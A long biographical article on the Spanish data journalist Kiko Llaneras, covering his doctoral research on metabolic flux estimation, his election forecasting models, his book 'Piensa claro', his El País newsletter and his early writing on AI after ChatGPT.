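# Kiko Llaneras: from engineering research to data journalism and writing about AI

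## From engineering research to El País, up to 2016

Kiko Llaneras (Alicante, 1981) is a Spanish engineer and data journalist who leads the data and graphics team at the newspaper El País. The start-up conference South Summit gives his title as head of data and visualization on its speaker page *Kiko Llaneras*. He came to journalism after about ten years of university research and teaching.

El País is a centre-left daily that first appeared in Madrid in 1976 and belongs to the media group PRISA. It has the most print readers of any general-interest daily in Spain, about 854,000 in the first survey of 2026. Most of its paying readers are now online, however. Its print circulation averaged about 52,000 copies in 2024, and it had about 404,000 subscribers at the end of that year.

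Data journalism is reporting that centres on analysing data to answer a stated question. Charts and maps are one way to show the result. In 2021 the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es, described the work as collecting accurate data, analysing them and presenting them in articles or graphics. Llaneras told Arias (2024), in the interview *Kiko Llaneras, periodista de datos (El País)*, that people tend to ask where the data came from or how the team drew the charts, but that the hard part is working out which questions can and cannot be answered with the data. Ribera-Carbonell and Arias-Robles (2025), in *Evolución del uso de lenguajes de programación y herramientas digitales*, rank data journalism among the most technically demanding specialisms in the Spanish media, with programming in a leading role.

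### Degree, doctorate and teaching

Llaneras took a first degree in automation and industrial electronics, then a doctorate at the Polytechnic University of Valencia. His online profiles differ on the field of the doctorate. Penguin Random House's author page, *Kiko Llaneras*, lists it as "industrial engineering". The profile *Kiko Llaneras* from Real Instituto Elcano, a Madrid think tank, lists industrial automation and electronics engineering, which is close to the name of his first degree. The *About us* page of Politikon, the political blog he helped to found, lists "Industrial Computation".

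The university's record lists his thesis, *Interval and Possibilistic Methods for Constraint-Based Metabolic Models*, under his full name, Francisco Llaneras Estrada. It gives the department as Systems Engineering and Automation, the supervisor as Jesús Picó, and the date as 15 March 2011. The title page of the text he deposited is dated 15 March 2010, probably a misprint, since the university's recommended citation also has 2011. The title page also names the university's institute for automation and industrial computing, which may be where Politikon's version came from.

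A fellowship from the Spanish Ministry of Education supported Llaneras's doctorate, part of which he spent abroad under Georges Bastin and Vassily Hatzimanikatis. He taught at Valencia and was a lecturer at the University of Girona, where he continued to work on models for computational biology and biotechnology. His thesis deals with a yeast and hamster cells as well as bacteria, so Arias's summary of the decade as research on mathematical models of bacteria is a little narrow.

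### Estimating what nobody can measure

A living cell takes in substances such as glucose and turns them into energy, building material and waste through a network of chemical reactions. The rate of each reaction is called a metabolic flux. Together, the fluxes describe what the cell is doing at a given moment, which matters to companies that grow cells in tanks. But the usual measurements cover only the liquid around the cells, so researchers have to calculate the rates inside.

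During his doctoral years, for example, Llaneras co-wrote *A procedure for the estimation over time of metabolic fluxes* (Llaneras and Picó, 2007). The procedure starts with the concentrations of a few substances in the liquid and the quantity of cells. It uses the speed at which the concentrations change to work out the fluxes into and out of the cells, then estimates all the other fluxes.

That step depends on a piece of bookkeeping. Inside the cell, intermediate substances get used up about as fast as they form, so for each of them the total inflow must equal the total outflow. Write the fluxes as a list, v, and the reactions as a table, S, with a row for each substance and a column for each flux. An entry in the table is positive where the flux produces the substance, negative where it consumes it, and zero where the two have nothing to do with each other. The balance for every substance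 at once is then

S·v = 0

A network normally has more fluxes than substances, so the equations alone allow infinitely many solutions. Traditional metabolic flux analysis uses enough measurements to leave a single solution, and it treats each measurement as exact. Flux balance analysis, a widely used alternative, needs fewer measurements but assumes that the cell optimizes something, such as its growth rate, and that the researcher knows what it is. Llaneras and Picó were wary of that assumption for a culture that changes from day to day, because what the cells optimize might change too.

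They used what they call the Flux Spectrum Approach, which keeps every solution consistent with the evidence. The balances rule out some solutions, as does the knowledge that certain reactions run in only one direction. The method treats each measurement as a range of values instead of a single number. It then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the smallest and largest values of each unknown flux that fit all these conditions, and gives the range between them as the result.

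An invented cell with three flows shows how the method works. A substance enters at rate v1 and leaves by two routes, at rates v2 and v3. The table S has one row, (1, −1, −1), and the balance is v1 − v2 − v3 = 0. Suppose a sensor measures v1 as 10 units an hour, within 5%, so between 9.5 and 10.5, and neither exit can run backwards. Traditional analysis can't determine v2 and v3, because one equation and one measurement aren't enough to solve for two unknowns. The interval method still gives a weak answer, that v2 and v3 each lie between 0 and 10.5.

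If we also know that the first exit cannot carry more than 4 units, the range for v2 shrinks to between 0 and 4. The least v3 can be is then 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, and the most is 10.5 − 0 = 10.5. More than half of the substance must therefore leave by the second exit, although nobody has measured either one. The two flows cannot take just any pair of values from their ranges, since v2 at 4 and v3 at 10.5 would add up to more than can come in. If a later measurement put v2 at 12, no set of values would satisfy all the conditions, which would suggest that one of the measurements or assumptions was wrong.

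Llaneras and Picó tried the method on existing data from a culture of CHO cells, a Chinese hamster ovary line that drug makers use widely. The data were daily measurements of cell density and the concentrations of glucose, glutamine, lactate, alanine and ammonia. The network had 22 fluxes and 16 equations. Five measured fluxes, plus the assumption that the cells make two families of nucleotides at the same rate, were just enough for traditional analysis to calculate a single value for each remaining flux.

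Some of those numbers made little sense. Several fluxes jumped at 24 and 168 hours although the measured ones changed smoothly, and three reactions that run only forwards had negative fluxes at 24 hours. The two researchers raised the glucose flux at 24 hours by 2%, lowered the lactate flux by 5%, and made similarly slight changes at 168 hours. The spikes shrank or disappeared, so ordinary measurement error could have caused them.

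The interval method avoided the spikes when it used a band of 5% around each measured flux, or a small fixed margin for values near zero. The uncertainty varied widely between fluxes. For an early step in the breakdown of glucose, the average range was about 6% of the flux's highest value. For the step that leads from pyruvate towards the cell's main energy cycle, it was 90%, so a single number for that flux would have been close to meaningless.

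When they then removed the nucleotide assumption, the method still gave a range for all 17 unknown fluxes, but the ranges were on average 39% wider. Dropping the alanine measurement instead widened them by 122%, dropping glutamine by 155% and dropping ammonia by 196%. Glucose and lactate mattered most, since the method could estimate only 10 of the 17 fluxes without lactate and only 7 without glucose. Adding a known flux for carbon dioxide narrowed the ranges by about 71% on average, but Llaneras and Picó had to assume its values because the original experiment did not include them.

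The ranges are sure to contain the true values only if the bands around the measurements are wide enough. The data also included no measurements from inside the cells, so the test compared two calculations. It could reveal where traditional analysis broke a known rule, as with the negative values, but could not directly confirm the new estimates.

A plain range also gives every value inside it the same weight. Llaneras, Sala and Picó (2009), in *A possibilistic framework for constraint-based metabolic flux analysis*, therefore used possibility theory, which grades values by how compatible they are with the evidence. The aim was still to use scarce data to separate the possible from the impossible, without promising a precise figure. *Validation of a constraint-based model of Pichia pastoris metabolism under data scarcity* (2010) applied the method to a yeast network with 44 fluxes and 36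 equations. Only seven of the nine measurements added new information, one fewer than a unique solution required, but the one-way reactions supplied enough further information for an estimate.

### Politikon

Llaneras was still working on his doctorate when Politikon, a political analysis blog and collective, was formed. Its members were academics and independent professionals who, by Politikon's own account, met in 2010 to promote discussion of evidence-based policy in the social sciences. They wanted a meeting point between universities, the media and citizens, and described the project as independent and nonpartisan.

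It is less clear who founded Politikon than when it was founded. Real Instituto Elcano calls Llaneras a co-founder, and Arias also says he took part in the founding. The sociologist Jorge Galindo became co-editor around 2011, according to CCCB LAB's profile *Jorge Galindo*. Politikon's description of its team, which dates from the second half of 2015 at the earliest, lists ten members, among them the political scientists Pablo Simón and Roger Senserrich and the economists Elena Costas and María Ramos. Most members worked in the social sciences. The engineers were Llaneras and Juan Font, who looked after the technology.

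At Politikon, Llaneras covered data and surveys, and the team page describes him as a data visualization enthusiast. He also began forecasting elections in those years, in 2012 by his own account. The collective published some of its code on GitHub, including scripts for analyzing support for independence in Catalonia, scripts that tracked the effect of general strikes on electricity consumption in real time, and replication code for a study of ideological distance and voting.

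### Jot Down, El Español and El País

Besides writing for Politikon, Llaneras wrote for the Spanish cultural magazine Jot Down for years and took part in the launch of El Español, an online newspaper that opened in 2015. He was still teaching at Girona when Politikon wrote its team page, so his university work overlapped with at least some of this.

Llaneras has written for El País since 2016, using data and charts to explain subjects such as elections, social change, pandemics and football matches. He was still publishing research that year. In July, he and four co-authors released software for the interval and possibilistic methods in *PFA toolbox* (Morales, Bosque and colleagues, 2016), on which he is the last author. The software runs in MATLAB, a programming environment common in engineering, and lets other researchers apply both methods to their own measurements and plot the results.

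Llaneras links the two careers through the scientific method. He told Arias that it is the main manual his team at El País follows, and that research and journalism both rely on it to find out what is true. The main difference is that a newspaper has to work fast, so the team treats its answers as partial and provisional, and uses words such as "could" or "perhaps" to tell readers so. It also explains its sources and methods. Deadlines sometimes prevent the team from making its work fully reproducible, but he wants others at least to be able to check it. He thinks readers cope well with uncertainty and journalists should not underestimate them.

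## Election forecasting and public predictions

The election forecasts Llaneras began making in 2012 pose a problem similar to the one in his thesis. A poll, like a sensor in a tank of cells, gives an imprecise measurement, and the forecaster has to infer from it something nobody has measured, in this case who will have a majority in parliament. In March 2024 he told Arias that the work had moved from traditional polls to models that turn polls into probabilities. He gives the chance that a party will reach a majority instead of predicting exactly how many seats it will win.

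Llaneras published an early version of his election forecasting model at El Español, before he joined El País, for the general election of 20 December 2015. He described it on Politikon in *Who will win the next Spanish elections?* (2015). The model combined dozens of polls with historical data and ran 15,000 simulations, each a possible election result drawn at random based on how far polls have missed in the past. His July 2023 model for El País also ran 15,000 simulations, according to the statistics blogger José Luis Cañadas Reche in *Meta-análisis. Agregando encuestas* (2023).

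### From polls to probabilities

The first step is to average the polls. Each poll comes with the pollster, sample size, date and percentage for each party. Cañadas Reche took these data from Wikipedia, at Llaneras's suggestion, to calculate his own average in *Meta-análisis. Agregando encuestas II* (2024). A poll average normally gives more weight to large and recent polls. If a party has 30% in a poll with a weight of 3 and 34% in a poll with a weight of 1, its average is 31%. Llaneras does not give his weights in his 2015 post, or explain what he did about pollsters that tend to favour one side.

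Averaging polls reduces random sampling error, but not errors that all the pollsters share. For example, every poll may underestimate a party whose voters are less willing to answer questions. The second step is therefore to compare old polls with actual results and measure the usual gap. Llaneras mentions historical data in the post, but does not say which elections he used or how he used past errors to calculate a range for the next one.

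A small experiment by Cañadas Reche shows what happens without this step. Just before the July 2023 election, he fed 23 polls into a statistical model he had built for fun and drew 12,000 possible results from it. In 90% of them, the Socialist party (PSOE) had between 26.5% and 29.8% of the vote. It won 31.7%. His range came only from the polls, so it left too little room for an error common to nearly all of them. He had warned that a serious attempt would need more polls, estimates for each province and a calculation of seats, and added that Llaneras already did all of this well for El País.

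Llaneras then runs simulations, each of which starts from the poll average and adds a random error to every party's share. The errors have to be linked, because one party's gain is another's loss, and because a party that does better than expected in one province usually does so in others. If each province had a separate error, most of the errors would cancel out and the forecast would look far too certain. Llaneras does not explain in the post how he links them.

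The fourth step turns votes into seats. Spaniards vote by province, so each simulation needs a result for every province, but most polls cover only the country as a whole. Many forecasters take a party's previous result in the province and add its national gain or loss since then. Llaneras also omits his own method for this step from the post and refers readers to El Español for details.

The last step is to count how often each outcome occurs in the 15,000 simulations. If two parties together reach a majority in 9,000 of them, the forecast gives that majority a 60% chance. Llaneras used the same simulations to estimate each party's total seats, its seats in each district and the chances of the possible majorities. He published the poll average alongside these estimates.

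### The last seat in a province

The lower house, the Congress of Deputies, has 350 seats, so a majority requires 176. Voters fill them in 52 contests, one for each of the 50 provinces and one each for the cities of Ceuta and Melilla. In each province, the D'Hondt rule divides the seats among parties with at least 3% of the vote. Officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, then assign the seats to the highest resulting numbers.

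Take an invented province with five seats and four parties, and two results that differ by a few points:

| Party | Votes (%) | Votes ÷ 2 | Seats | Votes (%) | Votes ÷ 2 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 2 | 38 | 19 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 2 | 28 | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 1 |

In the first result the five highest numbers are 40, 30, 20, 18 and 15, so B takes the last seat with half its vote. In the second they are 38, 28, 19, 18 and 16, and the last seat goes to D. (Dividing A's votes by 3 gives about 13, which is too low to win a seat in either case.)

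D takes the seat before gaining the whole four points, as soon as its vote passes half of B's. That happens once A and B have each lost 1.2 points to D, which leaves D with 14.4% and B with 28.8%. Suppose the poll average has D on 12%, and past errors follow a bell curve that puts its true share within 2 points of the average about two times in three. D would then pass 14.4% in about 12% of simulations, or roughly 1,700 out of 15,000. A projection with a single number per party would show no seats for D.

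One seat hardly matters in a chamber of 350, but a polling error that favours B in this province probably favours it in others too, so several last seats can move the same way. When two parties are close to the 176 seats needed for a majority, that is enough to create or remove one.

### The elections of 2015 to 2023

Spain held five general elections in these years. The main national parties were the centre-right People's Party (PP), the centre-left PSOE, the left-wing Podemos and later Sumar, the centrist Ciudadanos and the far-right Vox. None came near the 176 seats needed for a majority.

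| Election | PP | PSOE | Other national parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 123 | 90 | Podemos and allies 69, Ciudadanos 40 |
| June 2016 | 137 | 85 | Unidos Podemos 71, Ciudadanos 32 |
| April 2019 | 66 | 123 | Ciudadanos 57, Unidas Podemos 42, Vox 24 |
| November 2019 | 89 | 120 | Vox 52, Unidas Podemos 35, Ciudadanos 10 |
| July 2023 | 137 | 121 | Vox 33, Sumar 31 |

Eight days before the first of these votes, Llaneras wrote that an overhaul of the party system was a safe bet and that electing a prime minister would probably take a coalition. He was right about the party system, as Podemos and Ciudadanos entered Congress. No party could govern alone, according to the consultancy LLYC (2016), and the parties failed to agree on a government, so Spaniards voted again in June 2016.

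Many polls for that second vote showed Unidos Podemos, an alliance led by Podemos, overtaking the PSOE, but it finished 14 seats behind. *Análisis encuestas electorales* (2017), a study from the Autonomous University of Madrid, describes the polls' error as notable and the criticism as widespread. A model that draws on past errors would have given such a result some chance, but how much depends on details that Llaneras's post leaves out.

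The July 2023 election was a harder case because polls put PP and Vox almost exactly at the threshold for a joint majority. The pollster YouGov's first estimate gave them 176 seats, the minimum they needed. Its final estimate, *PP and Vox would take exactly half of seats*, gave them 175, with 133 for PP and 42 for Vox, and YouGov said they could equally well end up above or below a majority. A projection in The Corner, a Spanish business news site, also gave them 176. On election night, the pollster GAD3 projected 150 seats for PP and 31 for Vox, five more than they needed, according to Crónica Económica.

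PP and Vox won 170 seats, six short of a majority, and the Socialist Pedro Sánchez stayed on as prime minister. YouGov's final estimate for the two parties was only five seats too high. Its first was six too high, which would have given them a majority. The next day, Cañadas Reche added a note to his post saying that the poll average had clearly underestimated the PSOE but had done fairly well on the other main parties.

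Llaneras's 2015 post and Cañadas Reche's description of the 2023 model explain much of the method, but neither gives the probabilities Llaneras published just before each vote. Measuring the model's accuracy in these elections would require those probabilities.

### The election of 29 November 2026

Spain voted again on 29 November 2026. PP won and had an absolute majority with Vox, while the PSOE lost ground, according to *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (Europa Press, 2026). Late that evening, *Feijóo gana las elecciones del 29N* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reported 132 seats for PP, 53 for Vox, 115 for the PSOE and two for a joint list of PP and UPN, a party from Navarre. *PP y Vox ponen fin a la era de Sánchez* (Rodríguez, 2026) put the right's total at 186 in a slightly later count.

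The polls had pointed to a PP win. Telecinco's *El último día para publicar encuestas* (2026) reported that 23 November was the last day for publishing them, so they could not pick up any change in the final days before the vote. Five poll averages in El Español's *Cinco promedios de encuestas pronostican que el PP ganará las elecciones* (2026) gave PP 125 to 131 seats, and PP and Vox together 189 to 194. These averages were slightly low for PP and several seats too high for Vox.

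The state pollster, the CIS, was the exception, putting the PSOE almost ten points ahead, according to Qué!'s *Las encuestas del 29N dan la victoria a Feijóo* (2026). The election shows why weights matter, because giving the CIS a large weight, perhaps for its resources, would have pulled the average a long way towards the losing side.

The five averages overestimated the right's total by three to eight seats, about as much as YouGov did in 2023. This time PP and Vox still won a majority, with ten seats to spare. Two weeks earlier, El Español's *Por qué esta vez no será como en 2023* (2026) had argued that the right would have a majority even if the polls failed as badly as in 1993, 1996 or 2023.

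Some forecasters also gave probabilities. In October, Llaneras's Politikon colleague Pablo Simón put the chance of a PP and Vox majority at 90% in laSexta's *La predicción de Pablo Simón para el 29N* (2026), but noted that nobody had voted yet. El Español's *En 6.000 simulaciones ante el 29-N, Sánchez sólo tiene el 0,1%* (2026) gave a much more confident forecast, in which the right fell short of a majority in only 0.1% of simulations, or about six of 6,000. A figure that small depends heavily on how large an error the model's designers allow for. Neither forecast was Llaneras's, but both are useful for testing what forecasters commit to when they give a probability.

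### What a probability commits a forecaster to

Llaneras thinks the evasive forecasters are the ones who avoid numbers. A commentator can make broad claims about a presidential election, lean first one way and then the other, and afterwards find something that turned out to be right. Giving a probability leaves less room for that. Llaneras admitted to Arias that talking in probabilities can still sound like saying nothing definite, since a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance can point to the other 20% if it doesn't happen.

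The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, makes it possible to test both views. In its simplest form it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. An 80% forecast costs 0.2² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. "It could go either way" has no p, so nobody can score it.

The score also removes the incentive to exaggerate or hedge, because forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 80%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 80% (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), 0.20 for claiming certainty, and 0.25 for retreating to 50%.

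But the critics are right about a single event. In November, Simón's 90% forecast had a squared error of 0.01 and El Español's 99.9% forecast had almost none, so the bolder forecast scored better. This is weak evidence that 99.9% was the correct probability, since an event with a 90% chance also happens nine times out of ten. If the right had fallen short, the squared errors would have been 0.81 and almost 1.

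Even five elections are too few to tell a good forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose the good forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, and the overconfident one's only 60% of the time. If each makes five independent predictions, the good one will get at least two wrong about 26% of the time, and the overconfident one will get at least four right about 34% of the time. After a hundred predictions, their average Brier scores would probably be close to 0.16 and 0.28, making the two forecasters much easier to tell apart.

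The province forecasts don't solve this problem, because the same national polling error can make many of a model's 52 constituency predictions wrong at once. They are therefore much weaker evidence than 52 predictions about unrelated events. Llaneras has the stronger argument about vague claims, but giving a probability is a real commitment only if the forecaster keeps making forecasts and publishes the results.

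### Yearly predictions and sport

Llaneras publishes yearly predictions in his newsletter, giving each event a numerical probability that readers can compare with their own expectations. At the end of the period, he reviews what he got right and wrong. The probabilities come from his own judgement, not from a simulation model. He told Arias that turning subjective predictions into numbers was a fairly recent experiment, and that readers liked the reviews.

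The American columnist Matthew Yglesias publishes a similar list of predictions. In *What I got wrong in 2025* (2026), he included a prediction that Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela, which had already happened by the time the post appeared. Because he had not published the prediction before the event, he had to ask readers to trust that he had written it before Christmas.

A forecaster's Brier score also depends on which questions they choose. Someone who predicts mostly near-certainties will score very well but tell readers little, and may outscore a better forecaster who takes on hard questions. A fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same questions.

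Spain's top football division plays 380 matches a season, so a forecaster can learn more about a model's accuracy in one year than from decades of general elections. Llaneras told Arias that his sports forecasts, like the electoral ones, had been successful, but he described them mainly as a way of explaining science to the public. Football fans already know that the better team sometimes loses, so a 70% chance is easier to understand in football than in politics. A good record in football wouldn't show that an election model works, because football and election models use different data and fail for different reasons.

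### Prediction platforms

On a prediction platform, many people estimate the probabilities of the same events, and the site scores their accuracy. Llaneras compared these platforms to a Wikipedia for forecasts and gave the example of whether Ukraine would have a peace agreement before 2026. Users discuss such questions, share what they know and change their estimates when news arrives. Some are amateurs, while others are experts or even have inside information, and the scoring encourages them to take forecasting seriously.

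He argued that the platforms had proved valuable for anticipating developments in the war in Ukraine because they combined many people's knowledge and updated quickly, not because their users knew more than professional journalists. He saw them as an extra tool for reporters, especially in a crisis.

The Brier score, where lower is better, supports part of that case. Suppose one user gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%. If it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while their averaged forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.585 and the averaged forecast scores 0.5625. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. It can still score worse than the best of them and, like a poll average, it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

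Since that interview, the fastest growth has been in prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet money and the price works as a probability. Monthly activity there rose from under $100 million in early 2024 to more than $13 billion by late 2025, according to El Cronista's *La fiebre de las apuestas* (2025). Money gives people a reason to correct a bad price. Insiders can improve the forecast both on platforms that score forecasts and on markets, but on a market they can do so at the expense of whoever took the other side of the bet.

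## The book "Piensa claro" and the newsletters

Llaneras turned the habits behind his forecasts and reporting into a popular book, *Piensa claro* ("Think clearly"), which Debate published in Spain in 2022. Its full subtitle, listed on Audible, refers to eight rules for deciphering the world and succeeding in the age of data. The publishers' descriptions highlight the book's stories and do not list the rules. According to the Spanish description, reproduced on the British book site LoveReading, Llaneras teaches readers to distrust their intuition, avoid common errors and make reliable predictions.

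In "Piensa claro", Llaneras explains, among other things, why so many footballers are born in January and what sequence of errors caused the Chernobyl disaster. Most of these cases are well documented elsewhere, and they illustrate the reasoning he wants readers to learn.

### The reasoning behind the examples

Spanish youth football groups children by birth year, so a boy born in January may compete with one almost a year younger. At eight, that gap is more than a tenth of his life. Coaches tend to pick the bigger and better coordinated children, who then get more training and harder matches, so part of their early advantage becomes a real difference in skill.

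A small initial advantage can have a large effect on who gets selected. Suppose ability at a trial follows a bell curve, and boys born in January are on average half a standard deviation ahead of those born in December. A randomly chosen January boy would beat a randomly chosen December boy only about 64% of the time. But if an academy sets a standard that only 5% of the December boys meet, about 13% of the January boys will meet it. The academy would take more than twice as many January boys, although the two groups have the same natural talent.

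In England, where academies count the year from September, autumn birthdays are overrepresented, so the month itself is not the cause. Someone who studied only professional players might look for a cause in the players, but the explanation is how clubs selected them as children.

The Spanish description also asks how we knew that the COVID-19 vaccines would work. The best evidence came from randomized trials, which deal with the kind of hidden difference that distorts the football figures. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech divided about 43,000 volunteers at random into two groups of nearly equal size, and gave one the vaccine and the other a placebo. The main analysis counted 170 cases of COVID-19, of which 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore

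1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

If the vaccine had done nothing, the cases should have split about 85 to 85, and chance would rarely have moved either number by more than 13. Because the researchers assigned the vaccine at random, differences in age, health or caution could not plausibly explain the gap. The trial could not show how long the protection would last, or how well it would hold against later variants.

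Chernobyl is a harder case because it had no single cause. In April 1986, the plant's operators ran a safety test on one of its reactors. A request from the electricity grid's controllers had delayed the test, so a less prepared night shift carried it out. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level. To raise it, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which slow the reaction. The design was unstable at low power, and when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the returning rods briefly sped the reaction up.

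If any one of these conditions had been absent, the reactor might not have exploded. Llaneras told Arias that two ideas are essential to his work: things happen for several reasons at once, and data can help untangle those reasons. His team starts out sceptical of easy answers and obvious explanations.

Chains of errors are also more likely than they seem. Suppose a disaster requires four faults, and each occurs in one test out of ten. If the faults are independent, all four will occur together in one test out of 10,000. But a rushed schedule can cause several faults at once. If the first fault raises the chance of each of the others to 50%, all four will occur together in one test out of 80.

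On its page for the English edition, *Think Clearly* (2025), Penguin asks how Barack Obama made decisions and slept so peacefully as president. In a 2012 Vanity Fair profile, Obama told Michael Lewis that easy problems never reached the president's desk, and that any decision there had a 30 to 40% chance of not working. He said the important thing was to be comfortable with how he had made the decision.

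The arithmetic supports him. A president who takes ten independent decisions, each with a 65% chance of success, will succeed in all ten only about 1.3% of the time. At least one failure is almost certain even if every choice was the best available, so judging each decision only by its result would punish good judgement. But a careless leader can use the same excuse, and it would take a long record to distinguish careless leaders from good ones, as it does with forecasters.

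An earlier English description, on the bookseller Tomlinsons' *Think Clearly* page, mentions the "ridiculous prejudice" that kept the Houston Rockets from signing the Spanish basketball player Marc Gasol in 2007. Lewis also told this story in *The Undoing Project* (2016). The team's statistical model rated Gasol highly, but the scouts had seen a shirtless photograph of him and mocked his body with a nickname. The Los Angeles Lakers took him with the 48th pick of that year's draft. He became the league's best defensive player in 2013 and a champion in 2019.

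The story illustrates well how a vivid impression can outweigh better evidence, but it is weak evidence that models beat scouts. If the model had also liked 20 other players whom everyone else ignored and who all failed, nobody would tell their stories. A fair test would compare the model's and the scouts' ratings of every player in several drafts.

### What the book adds

Several of these examples were already familiar to readers of popular books in English. Lewis had written about Gasol, and Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) had made the birthdays of Canadian ice hockey players famous. According to the Spanish description, the book also reveals the secret of a "superforecaster". The psychologist Philip Tetlock used that term for the most accurate amateurs in a large forecasting tournament, and he and Dan Gardner explained the term in *Superforecasting* (2015).

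Tomlinsons describes the book as a compilation of dozens of useful ideas and shortcuts, for choices as ordinary as picking a school or a vacuum cleaner. It does not depend on new discoveries. Llaneras mainly adds his own experience of forecasting in public and reporting to a deadline. He also brought the material together for Spanish readers, with more local examples.

In an essay published soon after the book, Llaneras (2023) argued that logic distinguishes rational scrutiny, and that it belongs to neither the sciences nor the humanities. He also does not think that clear thinking is limited to people who are good at mathematics.

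### The English edition and the translations

The English edition, *Think Clearly: Eight Simple Rules to Succeed in the Data Age*, came out as a 288-page e-book on 23 January 2025. According to South Summit's speaker page, the book is a bestseller in Spain, and translations into Korean, German, Chinese and Japanese were under way by mid-2026. The page includes no sales figures.

Penguin quotes several experts who praise the book. Adam Kucharski, who writes about the mathematics of epidemics and betting, recommends it to anyone who wants to get better at interpreting and explaining data. Alberto Cairo, who holds a chair in visual journalism at the University of Miami, calls it invaluable for sharpening critical thinking. Penguin's New Zealand page also quotes the Oxford economist Max Roser, who calls it a must-read.

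Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so readers can learn little from them about a book's weaknesses. John Burn-Murdoch, chief data reporter at the Financial Times, praises Llaneras's journalism in general and does not mention the book. Another quotation, about common sense in "the data jungle", comes from El País, where Llaneras works.

### The El País newsletter

El País had published Llaneras's weekly newsletter for four years by April 2024, according to Carvajal (2024) in *‘La newsletter de Kiko Llaneras’ (El País) gana el IV Premio*, so it probably began around 2020. The newsletter is short and offers explanations, charts and predictions about the news on many subjects. Llaneras leads the team that produces it.

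In March 2024 the newsletter had 35,000 subscribers, about 10% of the people who paid to read El País, according to Arias. According to South Summit, more than 42,000 of the paper's subscribers read it by mid-2026, an increase of about 20%. Some of that increase may reflect growth in the newspaper's own subscriptions, and sign-ups do not show how many people open each issue. The El País newsletter is the only one listed in Llaneras's South Summit biography, though many journalists now run independent newsletters on Substack.

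In April 2024 the newsletter won the Vicente Verdú Prize for journalism and innovation, worth €6,000. The journalists' association of Elche, a city near Alicante, awards the prize jointly with the local Miguel Hernández University and the city council, which pays for it. The prize attracted 45 entries, more than twice as many as the year before.

The jury praised the newsletter's brevity, friendly tone and original use of data journalism to explain complex subjects in simple, conversational language. Carvajal also reports that the jury considered it a pioneer because it was one of the first newsletters with a personal voice at a Spanish newspaper, and saw it as an example of what can make a subscription more valuable. The runners-up were more conventional data stories. In one, elDiario.es found more than a million homes in flood-prone areas of Spain, and in the other, El Confidencial traced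 how the country's number ones had changed since 1980.

These reasons concern the newsletter's form, reach and value to the newspaper. The jury did not mention the accuracy of the newsletter's predictions. The jury's seven members included Carvajal and Arias, who both teach on the university's master's degree in journalism innovation. Arias had published his interview with Llaneras a month earlier. Both knew the work well, but their accounts of it are not fully independent of the prize.

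At the ceremony that June, Llaneras said that one of the main principles of journalism was knowing how to make complex ideas simple, according to AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación's *Kiko Llaneras recibe el IV Premio Vicente Verdú de Periodismo e Innovación* (2024).

### Writing for the person he was two weeks ago

Llaneras told Arias that his rule is to write for the person he was two weeks earlier, before he had read about the subject and talked to experts. He still remembers what he did not know then, which helps him decide what to explain. He also remembers what surprised him and builds the story around it.

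The rule is a practical answer to what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, which is that people who understand something find it hard to imagine not understanding it. Someone who learned a subject last week will probably include steps that an expert of twenty years may leave out as too obvious.

This method also affects his tone. Llaneras says that two weeks of research do not make him an expert, so he writes to readers as equals and is happy for his voice to carry less authority. He thinks nobody likes condescension. But a newcomer can mistake an old idea for a surprising one, or miss an objection that every specialist knows. Talking to experts and showing readers the sources both reduce that risk.

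Llaneras writes as an equal, but he prefers to make his own judgement visible, with a signature and the data behind it. He told Arias that newspapers used to leave analysis mostly to experts and other sources, which made the journalist seem absent, even though the journalist was always choosing whom to quote. Llaneras connects his approach with precision journalism, a movement that the American reporter Philip Meyer promoted in the 1970s to bring social science methods into newsrooms. He thinks a personal voice earns readers' trust online, as long as the work is rigorous.

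He makes a similar case for telling readers what the evidence leaves uncertain. He considers this practical as well as honest, because it prepares them to read critically and not to expect the whole truth from him. An editor might worry that this would make readers trust the newspaper less.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested that worry in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, and published the results in 2020. Some participants read only a figure on a subject such as migration or unemployment, while others also read that it was uncertain. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the text used words instead of a numerical range. The results support Llaneras's view that readers can cope with uncertainty, and suggest that his ranges and probabilities may serve them better than words such as "perhaps".

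## Writing about AI after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Two months later, El País published *ChatGPT is just the beginning* (2023), an article in English by Llaneras, Rizzi and Álvarez on how the technology might affect work, education, daily life and relations between the superpowers. They began by asking ChatGPT about its part in a technological revolution. Its answer mentioned enormous potential and ethical concerns, and they wrote that most tech experts felt the same way.

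Llaneras made his own argument that February in the magazine Letras Libres. His essay *Por una mirada híbrida* (2023) ("For a hybrid view") is about the kind of people who will do well alongside such systems.

### The hybrid view

Llaneras thought AI would blur the border between the sciences and the humanities a little more. His "hybrid view" means looking at problems with the tools of both. Arias traces the idea to an El País article on why nobody should have to choose between the two, published on 11 November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

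Language models gave Llaneras a new reason to value a hybrid profile. He expected that working with such machines would require hybrid people, or at least give them an advantage. The models work with text and don't follow rigid rules of the type "if A, then B". He found them more organic, as well as imperfect, biased and perhaps creative. The image generators of the time drew hands with six fingers, but he thought they chose colours and styles with better taste than he did.

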